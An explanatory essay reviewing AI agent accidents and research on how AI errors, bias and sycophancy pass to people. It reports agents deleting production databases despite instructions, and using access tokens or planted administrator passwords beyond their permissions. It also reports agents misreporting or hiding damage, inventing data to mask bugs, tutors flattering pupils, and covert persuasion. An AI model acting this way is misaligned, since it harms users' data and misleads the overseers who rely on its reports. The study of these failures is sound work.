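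Agents have caused many accidents, but nobody knows how often they fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events from 2022 to 2026. In 92 of these, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of the 92 did real harm. These figures are little help in estimating the risk of using an agent, because people seldom publicise harmless mistakes and the catalogue does not count the tasks that went well.

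### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software businesses, was using Replit to build an app for the community. Replit's agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary English, so its users don't have to be programmers. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. According to SaaStr, he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

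The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It could do this because Replit used the same database for testing and for live data, which Lemkin had not realised. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after some of its database queries returned no results. When Lemkin later questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked, but an explanation produced in this way is weak evidence of the cause.

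Lemkin noticed the loss in his next session and posted about it on 18 July. The agent acknowledged the deletion but told him he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version. By the next day he had tried Replit's rollback feature, and it worked. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

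SaaStr calls the agent's false statement a lie, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so the statement may have been an honest error. Either way, Lemkin nearly gave up on data that he could have recovered with one feature of the product. He told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

Lemkin also found that the agent had been hiding bugs with invented data and reports, and it once filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Invented records are harder to notice than the deletion was, because an app can run on them for months before anyone checks them.

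Within 72 hours of the incident, Replit announced separate databases for testing and live data, a mode in which the agent can only plan, and improvements to the agent's access to documentation. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. Changes the agent makes to the test database's structure still reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but only after the user approves them.

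### Two accidents from 2026

In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He already used AWS to host the courses of DataTalks.Club, a community that has more than 100,000 learners according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, as he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

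Both projects used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases. Terraform lists everything it manages in a *state file*, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing system and started to build a second copy. Grigorev noticed, stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He also copied the old state file to the new computer.

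The agent started using the old file without Grigorev noticing, and Terraform's list now described the real course platform. The agent then said it would delete everything on the list because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing items one by one. Grigorev thought the plan sounded logical and let it run.

The command deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, along with the automatic backups. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev found out the same evening because the site was down. AWS had another copy that he could not see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Without that copy, the records of older courses would have been permanently lost.

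In April an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine. The token gave access to the company's whole account at Railway, its hosting provider, and the agent used it to delete the storage volume that contained the database. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

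Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post preserved by Readwise that the newest backup the company could recover was three months old. Railway also had disaster backups at another site. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS got all its data back.

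| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds, by the agent's account | About an hour after work began | Nine seconds |
| Reach | One app's live data | 2.5 years of coursework | A firm serving many car rental businesses |
| Visibility | Noticed at the next session | Noticed the same evening | Reported to Railway within 10 minutes |
| Reversibility | Rollback worked by the next day | AWS restored a hidden copy after 24 hours | Railway recovered the data; 30-hour outage |

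These cases give mixed support to the idea that skilled people keep machines safe. Lemkin might have avoided the accident, or at least the scare afterwards, if he had known how Replit stored its data. But Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, had the skill to spot the mistake and had stopped using that skill when he let the agent run commands without reading the plans himself. His skill did help him rebuild the rest of the system quickly while AWS looked for the data. He now reads each plan the agent writes and runs the commands himself.

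### What determines the damage

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) note that in all three accidents the data survived in a place the agent could not reach. To test how much such protection matters, they gave six small AI models risky tasks, such as clearing out test data or freeing disk space, on nine kinds of database.

With standard settings, the share of trials with a permanent loss of protected data ranged from zero on one database, Cassandra, to 15% on two others. Cassandra automatically saves a copy of a table before anyone deletes or empties it. The share varied about as much between AI models, from 3.0% to 16.8%. A company might therefore gain as much from a database that keeps copies as from a safer model.

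The ranking of the databases is less certain than those figures suggest. In more than half the trials with a loss, the agent had destroyed only a spare copy of a table. The researchers had also cleared a log that might have let them recover data on MySQL, one of the worst performers. All the models were small, and stronger ones may make different mistakes. In a separate, more convincing test without any AI, Kaya and colleagues ran a fixed set of destructive commands on four databases. The minimum backups that the databases' makers recommend reversed every loss of protected data.

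Tighter permissions helped less consistently. A company can forbid an agent to delete whole tables, but the agent may need to delete single rows for its ordinary work. On four of the databases, restricted permissions hardly reduced the loss of original rows. A few agents also got round the limits, much as the agent at PocketOS did. In 24 of 4,032 trials, they found and used an administrator's password that the researchers had planted.

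Companies have a reason to blame an accident on permissions instead of the AI. The Financial Times reported, according to Reuters, that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was misconfigured access, not AI, and that any tool or person could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region. Both explanations could be right, since the agent may have both chosen a bad action and had more access than it needed. Amazon is also right that people make such mistakes, and none of these reports shows whether agents make them more often.

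### Repairing software and correcting people

After the PocketOS accident, Railway changed its software to delay every deletion by 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it. Its website already worked this way, but the older route the agent used did not. The change protected all of Railway's customers, including those who never heard about the accident.

Suppose instead that an AI tutor had wrongly taught 5,000 programmers that deleting a volume at Railway leaves its backups intact. The supplier could correct the lesson for new pupils at once, but would have to contact everyone who had already taken it. If 60% of them read the warning, and 80% of those remember it when they need it, 2,400 people would avoid the mistake and 2,600 might still make it.

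The other repairs also work less well on false beliefs. A company can check an agent's log to see which commands it ran and when, but a tutor's transcripts can show only what it taught each pupil, not who believed it, who passed it on to a colleague, or which decisions it affected. The company can restore yesterday's database, but it has no earlier copy of what its staff knew. It can also cut off an agent's access in minutes, whereas suspending every misinformed programmer would also stop most of their useful work.

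Mistaken beliefs usually cause harm more slowly than faulty agents do. A programmer who is wrong about backups loses nothing until they delete a volume. The first programmer to lose data this way can warn others, while thousands of copies of a faulty agent could make the same mistake on the same afternoon.

Software can also protect people from the effects of their own false beliefs. Railway's 48-hour delay would protect most of the misinformed programmers, even if they never learned the truth. But it works only because they act through Railway's system. The manager who leaves the exception for death and injury out of a contract has no such safeguard, unless the company makes everyone draft with software that checks for the exception.

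A central fix can also cause harm. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that some of the November 2026 outages came from patches for security flaws that AI had found. IT teams were hurrying to install the patches, some of which made systems fail. Agents acting on live systems did not cause these outages.

### Damage that backups cannot repair

In October 2026 an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of the Swedish *The Challenge*, a television competition, weeks before its release. The backup system had failed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the raw footage survived, so the producers could re-edit the season, but months of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

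Recovering all the data may not undo all the harm. Restoring the PocketOS database did not undo the disruption to customers who had spent 30 hours without it. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person or pays a fraudulent invoice, restoring a database does not retrieve the file or the money. An agent can also harm people who never chose to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

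Backups also work much better for errors that people notice quickly. One of Replit's plans keeps only seven days of history for live databases, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. If an agent recorded a wrong discount on every order for a month before anyone noticed, the last correct version would be gone. Even with a longer history, restoring the old version would erase that month's orders, so someone would have to correct the records one by one. An unnoticed error in a database can therefore be almost as hard to remove as a false belief.

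Logs help only if they record the right things and someone can interpret them. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents twice deleted tables from live systems. The log entries looked alarming, but reviewers found that both times the tables were temporary and a developer had meant to delete them. A harmful deletion could have produced a similar entry. The developers had also switched off the agents' requests for approval because answering them slowed their work.

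An agent's own report cannot safely replace a log. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, agents left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials in which they did damage, mostly because they reached their step limit before reporting. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the damage.

Asking for approval before each action has similar limits. A safety director at Meta told an agent to wait for approval before deleting emails, but it deleted them anyway. She thought the agent had lost the instruction when it summarised a long conversation to save space, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). The paper adds that a system can require approval for an exact command without being able to tell which files the command will delete. Grigorev saw the command that destroyed his course platform before it ran, but he could have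 recognised the danger only by checking which state file the agent was using.

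## A biased assistant whose errors outlast it

Cutting off a faulty AI stops it from doing more damage, but the people who worked with it may keep making its mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023) ran the closest laboratory test of this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Their AI was right about most cases but always wrong about one kind, like the chatbot that leaves the same exception out of every contract.

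### One kind of image

Participants looked at square images made up of 2,500 small cells, each dark pink or light yellow. The researchers described these as tissue samples from patients who might have "Lindsay Syndrome", an invented disease. A sample was positive if most of its cells were dark and negative if most were light. (For half the participants the colours were the other way round.) Everyone practised until they could apply this rule.

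Some participants also saw a label above each image, presented as an AI's verdict but actually written by the researchers. Of the 60 labels, 50 were correct, but every image with 40% dark cells was labeled positive when it should have been negative. The task was easy enough to do without help, and people working alone misclassified only about 6% of these images.

In Experiment 1, which tested 169 psychology students, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten problem images, compared with 0.7 for those working alone. This was ordinary automation bias, because the AI was still giving advice.

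The other two experiments tested what happened after people stopped using the AI. In Experiment 2, 199 adults recruited online sorted 60 images. Half of the adults used the AI, and then everyone sorted 25 more images without it. In Experiment 3, 197 adults sorted 40 images with the AI and 40 without it, with the order of the two sets chosen at random. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, later repeated the design of Experiment 2 with 86 medical students. The table shows how often people misclassified the problem images.

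| Participants | With the AI | After using the AI | Without having used it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adults, Experiment 2 | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Adults, Experiment 3 | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% |

The extra errors after the AI was removed therefore ranged from 13 to 26 percentage points, less than the 35% copying rate in the earlier count of faulty work. These figures are averages, and individual results differed widely. Results in Experiment 3 varied so much that some participants must have got most of the problem images wrong, while many others probably got few or none wrong.

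The error also spread to images that the AI had never labelled. After the AI was removed, people classified five new images that had no right answer because they contained equal numbers of dark and light cells. In Experiment 2, people who had used the AI called 58% of these images positive, in line with the AI's error, compared with 43% for those who had not used it. The figures were 74% and 53% in Experiment 3, and 76% and 39% among the medical students.

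The medical students may also have learned something useful. On the images that the AI had labelled correctly, the students who had used it went on to make almost no errors, while the others made errors on about 2%. But that is only about a dozen mistakes, and a few careless students could have made most of them.

### Noticing errors and practising first

Many people followed the AI even though they knew it made mistakes. Afterwards, 58% of those who had used the AI in Experiment 2 said they had noticed errors, as did 81% of participants in Experiment 3. They may have noticed some wrong labels without working out which images the AI always got wrong. Similarly, the manager of the machinery company might know that the chatbot can make mistakes and still not suspect its liability clauses.

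Sorting images alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors, though Vicente and Matute had expected it to. The people in Experiment 3 who started alone got 93% of the problem images right, but once the AI was introduced they made as many errors as those who had started with it. This suggests that skilled staff may not catch a machine's mistakes. The experiment ended there for this group, so it did not test whether earlier practice would have helped them recover after the AI was removed.

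### Slow readjustment or a learned error

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may have got used to reading the label instead of studying the image, and needed time to start looking carefully again. Or they may have learned a false rule from the AI's labels. The first problem might disappear within minutes, but a false rule could last much longer.

The evidence favours a learned error over carelessness. In Experiment 3, people did not clearly improve between the first and second halves of the images they sorted alone, although they should have if they were regaining their concentration. Carelessness should also have led to mistakes on images with 60% dark cells, which are as close to an even split as those with 40%, yet people who had used the AI got only 1% or 2% of them wrong.

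A false rule, such as treating any image with at least 40% dark cells as positive, would explain this pattern. Someone using that rule would misclassify the problem images, call the evenly split ones positive and still get the 60% images right. In Experiment 3, errors fell slightly after the AI was switched off, though the change from the last images with the AI to the first ones without it narrowly missed statistical significance. Vicente and Matute therefore go a little too far when they argue that errors did not fall.

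A better experiment would add a group whose AI makes as many mistakes, but at random across all the images. Both groups would come to rely on the labels, but only the group with the biased AI would see a pattern it could learn. If people are only slow to readjust, both groups should make about the same number of errors at first and then improve. If people learn a false rule, only the group with the biased AI should keep misclassifying the problem images, and some of its members should still do so a week later.

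The researchers could also ask people to estimate the share of dark cells before each answer. Someone who correctly estimates 40% and still answers "positive" has judged the image correctly but applied the wrong rule.

### Feedback between people and biased AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides more evidence that people learn an AI's bias. In two of its tasks, people had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, so they could not simply copy it or stop looking.

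In the first task, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the faces don't reliably predict a person's answer, favoring the more common answer improves the network's predictions. In an extreme test, the researchers trained a network on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", and it classified every set of faces as sad. An AI tutor could therefore be more biased than the people whose work it learned from.

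Another group of 50 people first did the task alone and called 50% of the sets sad. Then, after each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Over 300 sets, their first answers drifted towards the network's, and in the final block they called 61% of the sets sad. People who saw other people's answers instead did not drift. When the researchers passed off the network's answers as another person's, the figure rose only to 55%. The AI's influence therefore came partly from its more consistent answers and partly from people's belief that it was an AI.

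In the second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. One algorithm overstated the true figure by about 25 points on average. After 30 rounds with it, people's own estimates had shifted by about 2 points. In a follow-up with five times as many rounds, they shifted by about 5 points. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

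So people can pick up an AI's bias without realising how much it has changed them. The experiment does not show that the change lasts, because people still saw the algorithm's answers between giving their own.

A third experiment did test people after the AI's output was gone. The researchers used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, to make pictures of financial managers, and 85% showed white men. People were asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. But the second line-up came right after the pictures, so the effect might have faded by the next day.

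### What warnings can do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that accurate expectations of a system's performance may reduce automation bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning could also reduce bias inheritance. They used the same task in three new experiments with 616 people in total.

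In Experiment 1, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The other two experiments used a more general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the problem images after the AI was removed.

| Experiment | No warning | Warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 19% | 7% |
| 2 | about 28% | about 14% |
| 3 | 24% | 15% |

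Warned people made fewer errors in every experiment, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In Experiments 1 and 2, the warning reduced errors over the task as a whole, although in Experiment 1 the difference after the AI was removed was not statistically significant. In Experiment 3, warned people made almost as many errors as the others while the AI was on (32% against 35%), and the difference after it was removed was again not statistically significant.

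Experiment 3 also included people who never had the AI's help, and they misclassified 6% of the problem images. Vicente and Matute stress that warned people did not differ significantly from this group, while unwarned people did. But the warned group's error rate was still more than twice as high, so the warning probably reduced the inherited errors without eliminating them. The first two experiments also found no clear sign that warnings stopped the error from spreading to evenly split images.

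The wording seems to matter, though the difference in Experiment 1 was too small to show that one wording works better. A third group in that experiment read that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, which is equivalent to the warning that 20% were wrong. While the AI was on, this group misclassified 20% of the problem images, compared with 13% for those who read the warning and 29% for those who read neither statement.

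People who read neither message later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. The warning may therefore have helped mainly by reminding people to look at the images, rather than by telling them how often the AI failed.

Warnings about bias can also do harm. Vicente and Matute cite research in which such a warning made people trust a fair model less. A manager who distrusts everything a good AI tutor teaches will learn little from it.

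None of these experiments tested the effect of telling people, after they had stopped using the AI, exactly which images it had got wrong. Such a correction would be the closest equivalent to a supplier telling its customers about a faulty lesson, and it might work much better than a general warning.

### From labels to lessons

The AI in these experiments gave its verdict on each image without explanation, and people were trying to sort the images, not to learn from the AI. A tutor, by contrast, explains its answers, which could make an error more convincing or easier to spot.

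The evidence is mixed on whether errors in an AI's explanations stay with people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter? (2026)*, people classified architectural styles with help from an AI that explained its answers in text. Incorrect explanations left people worse at the task when they later worked alone. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student? (2024)*, explanations led people to repeat an AI's wrong answers while they were using it but brought no notable long-term gain in knowledge. If people learn little from an AI's explanations, they may not learn many errors from them either.

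Real pupils may be easier to mislead than the participants were. The researchers had taught the correct rule to all the participants, who could also check each label against the image. A beginner whose only teacher is a chatbot has neither advantage. But real pupils usually have more reason to care about the answer, whereas the online participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £1.30 whether or not they sorted the images correctly.

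The participants were also novices. Even the medical students were in their first or third year, and the task needed no medical knowledge. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute told Scientific American that the premise of the 2023 study was "not consistent with medical imaging". An experienced radiologist, who has seen thousands of scans, might be much less swayed by the AI, or might defer to it on the scans that are hardest to judge.

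The AI's fault also wasn't especially subtle, since it was wrong about one image in six. If the error were rarer, people would have fewer chances both to learn it and to notice it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions (2026)* describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased AI matched its racial preferences almost exactly. This shows how readily people follow a moderate bias, but they still had the AI's advice, so it doesn't show whether they would keep the bias once the advice was gone.

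Real AI systems often make errors in only one kind of case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI (2025)* explains that a system trained on too few examples of some outcome tends to favour the more common one.

### How long the errors last

Experiments have tracked inherited errors for only minutes. People sorted the final images right after the AI was switched off, and in the 2026 online experiments the whole session took about 14 minutes. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased recommendations can affect behaviour "in the long term", but their experiments did not test this. The 2025 paper calls for tests after a break, and Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the effect lasts.

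A case from a Toronto children's hospital suggests that people can absorb a model's patterns over a much longer period. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a clinician named Rickard who worked with a model for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. The model was in a silent trial, meaning its predictions did not guide anyone's care. Rickard still began to anticipate them, and over three years reduced the share of these children sent for invasive scans from 80% to 58%.

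The hospital regards the change as beneficial, and its researchers call it "induced belief revision". The change was in one clinician, who might have changed for other reasons. SickKids also notes that clinicians can develop such intuitions by collecting and labelling data, without seeing a model's output. But if a good model can change a clinician's practice without giving advice, a flawed one might too.

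In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for inherited errors on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The errors of three leading language models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, so checking one model against another would often have turned up the same mistake. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, people's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but this could be because they were moving towards the truth.

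That is only weak evidence against bias inheritance. If the models' influence was as small as Spiro's best estimate, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Metaculus forecasters are much more accurate than the models were, so they have little reason to copy them. Spiro also used the first forecast recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and few forecasters could have used it for long.

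## Tutors that flatter, mislead or persuade

A tutor built on a language model can agree with whatever a pupil already believes, which researchers call *sycophancy*. It can therefore make a different mistake for each pupil, as well as mistakes that are the same for everyone, like the one made by the assistant that labelled tissue samples.

Sycophancy comes partly from how companies train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the company trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that this training can favour agreement or flattery over accuracy. A sycophantic tutor is subtly misaligned because its makers want it to teach, but it has partly learned to please. The difference shows only when a pupil is wrong and does not want to hear it.

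### Giving in to a pupil

Suppose the manager of the machinery company leaves the exception for death and injury out of a clause, and the chatbot points this out. The manager replies that the company's old lawyer always wrote it that way. A sycophantic tutor would then say that the clause is probably fine for this kind of contract, when it should explain that the lawyer's version had the same problem. The manager would leave the lesson more confident in the mistake.

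Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, argue that tutors should have to pass a test for sycophancy. A tutor fails only if a pupil pushes it to agree with a false belief and it endorses the belief or obscures the error when it should correct it. Ordinary mistakes and tactful wording do not count as failures.

The EduFrameTrap test uses 360 misconceptions from six subjects. A simulated pupil states the misconception, the tutor responds, the pupil applies pressure, and the tutor responds again. The pupil may cite notes or a teacher, plead not to be told they are wrong, or defend the mistake with advanced jargon that doesn't belong in the lesson, such as relativity in basic mechanics. The table shows how often two models gave in.

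| Pressure from the pupil | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| All | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two models have similar totals but different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 gave in to pleas for reassurance 29% of the time in economics, while Claude gave in to jargon 30% of the time in chemistry. A school that compared only the totals would not know which pupils to worry about.

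These rates depend heavily on who judges the responses. The same two models served as judges, and GPT-5.2 marked none of its own responses as sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the judges' 530 disagreements themselves and ruled 520 of those responses sycophantic. They also rechecked 98 responses that both judges had passed and found ten of them sycophantic. If the same share of all the passed responses were sycophantic, the true rate would be about 23%. But the researchers may also have overcounted, because a warm correction can look much like giving in, and they were looking for examples of a problem they already considered serious.

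The test also doesn't show how often tutors give in during real lessons, because every simulated pupil was wrong and pushed back. Kasneci and Kasneci didn't test whether real pupils end up believing the misconceptions.

### Eleven kinds of harm

*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) defines 11 categories of harm, ranging from false information to emotional attachment to the tutor. In one example, a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x = 2. A tutor that replies with the correct answer and all the working has said nothing false, but the reply counts as harmful because it leaves the pupil nothing to do.

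The study tested 11 models on 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each conversation began with an ordinary problem and gradually steered the tutor towards a particular failure. Three AI judges then voted on whether the tutor had failed. The table gives the range of results across the three subjects for GPT-5-mini, the only one of the 11 models that people cannot download.

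| Kind of harm | Single questions | Conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| False or misleading information | 4–12% | 0–6% |
| Getting in the way of understanding | 50–64% | 82–93% |
| Weakening pupils' checks on their own work | 66–73% | 91–96% |
| Too much trust in, or dependence on, the tutor | 9–22% | 88–93% |

Across all the models, harm involving trust and dependence rose from 18% on single questions to 78% in conversations, while false or misleading information fell from 61% to 12%. Hazra and colleagues conclude that longer dialogue makes tutors worse. But the conversations also put more pressure on the tutor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Bigger models were not reliably better. In one model family, the largest did better than the smallest in 17 of 33 comparisons and worse in 14.

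The rates are high mainly because the researchers wrote the questions to provoke these failures and then kept the ones that seemed most likely to do so. The paper also overstates its results by reporting that every model exceeded 60% in at least five categories on single questions. GPT-5-mini exceeded 60% in at most three categories in any subject.

Much of the harm in SafeTutors is lost practice, as with GPT Base in the Turkish school, rather than false beliefs. False information seems to be a smaller problem in supervised lessons. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British classroom trial, human tutors checked 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, and found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

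### Learners who met a tutor's errors

Five errors in 3,617 messages would do little damage if pupils noticed them. To test whether learners notice a chatbot's errors, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a statistics chatbot that made specific factual errors on purpose (*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*). Their 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage its use.

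According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. The scores suggest that most people missed the errors, though some may have noticed one without reporting it.

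That gap of about 35 points happens to match the copying rate, *a*, in the earlier count of faulty work. But people solved these problems while they still had the chatbot, so some of their errors may not have lasted without it. The study was also not fully randomized. However, Li and colleagues report that undetected errors harmed learning, and in the experiments with biased labels, some errors lasted at least for minutes.

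Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for an expert, but a beginner knows little that an error could conflict with. Participants who knew less about statistics beforehand had larger drops in their scores, and participants who trusted the chatbot less reported errors correctly more often. Li suggests teaching students the basics first and introducing the chatbot later, when they are preparing for a test.

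Changing the chatbot's style helps a little. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), shorter replies made it easier for people to catch logical errors. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led people to adopt fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Pupils also cannot tell which replies to check if a tutor sounds unsure about all of them.

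Omissions may be the hardest errors to notice. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined AI feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can easily spot from convincing explanations that "silently" introduce wrong concepts. A student will probably object if the AI rejects €0.30 because the expected answer was 30 cents. But in six cases the AI explained when to use two measures of correlation without mentioning that one of them also suits ranked data. Its explanations sounded complete, like those of the chatbot that never mentions the exception for death and injury.

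### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The tutors discussed so far aimed only to please people. A company, a government or a misaligned AI could also use a tutor to push pupils towards a particular belief.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and had American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their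 view.

The covert arguments moved people's views by 0.034 SD, and the open conversation by 0.36 SD. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could easily be chance, although the full set of three questions gave slightly better evidence of a small effect.

When its argument was hidden, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news to the app to create more openings. The mentions typically ran to 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 for the open argument. Even among people who saw the hidden argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 SD.

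Timing may also explain part of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas someone in the covert group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. Among people whose chats had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, though this comparison is less reliable because it depends on what people chose to discuss.

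A tutor has a much easier job than this chatbot did, because the pupil has come for an economics lesson and expects a long explanation. The tutor doesn't have to wait for economics to come up in a chat about holiday plans.

A smaller experiment in the same study more closely resembled a slanted lesson. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account moved views by 0.168 SD, about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.101 SD.

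The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and was slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would lose customers as a result. That risk protects adults who choose their own chatbot, but pupils usually cannot replace a tutor their school has bought.

### Arguing better than experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive AI can be when it has someone's full attention. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, the AI persuaded people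 to give over three times as much extra money to charity as the canvassers did.

The AI won mostly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Making more claims made a conversation more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A pupil's sense of having learned a lot is therefore poor evidence that a tutor is honest.

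When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If it faded at a steady rate, it halved about every three and a half months, with a margin of error from two to five months. This is a rough estimate of *h*, the half-life of a learned error in the earlier count. It may be too low for a working skill, because these people had one conversation and no reason to think about it again, while a manager who writes the same faulty clause every week keeps practising the mistake.

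### Flattery in real conversations

Experiments show how chatbots can affect people, but not how often they do. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or with its data, used an AI model to check 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

In about 1 in 1,300 conversations, Claude did something that could severely distort a user's view of reality, such as confirming a delusion or inventing information. Milder cases, such as failing to correct a mistaken statistic, occurred in roughly 1 in 60. Flattering agreement was the most common cause of moderate and severe distortion. Some users described being followed or spied on, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" as their stories grew. About 1 in 2,100 conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted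 on it.

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would be severe cases.

Conversations about education and careers were among the safest. Fewer than 1% of them had a moderate or severe risk of any kind, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. This is only partly reassuring about sycophantic tutors, because an AI classifier that can recognise when a chatbot has endorsed an imaginary government plot may still miss a plausible mistake about contract law, especially if it would make the same mistake itself.

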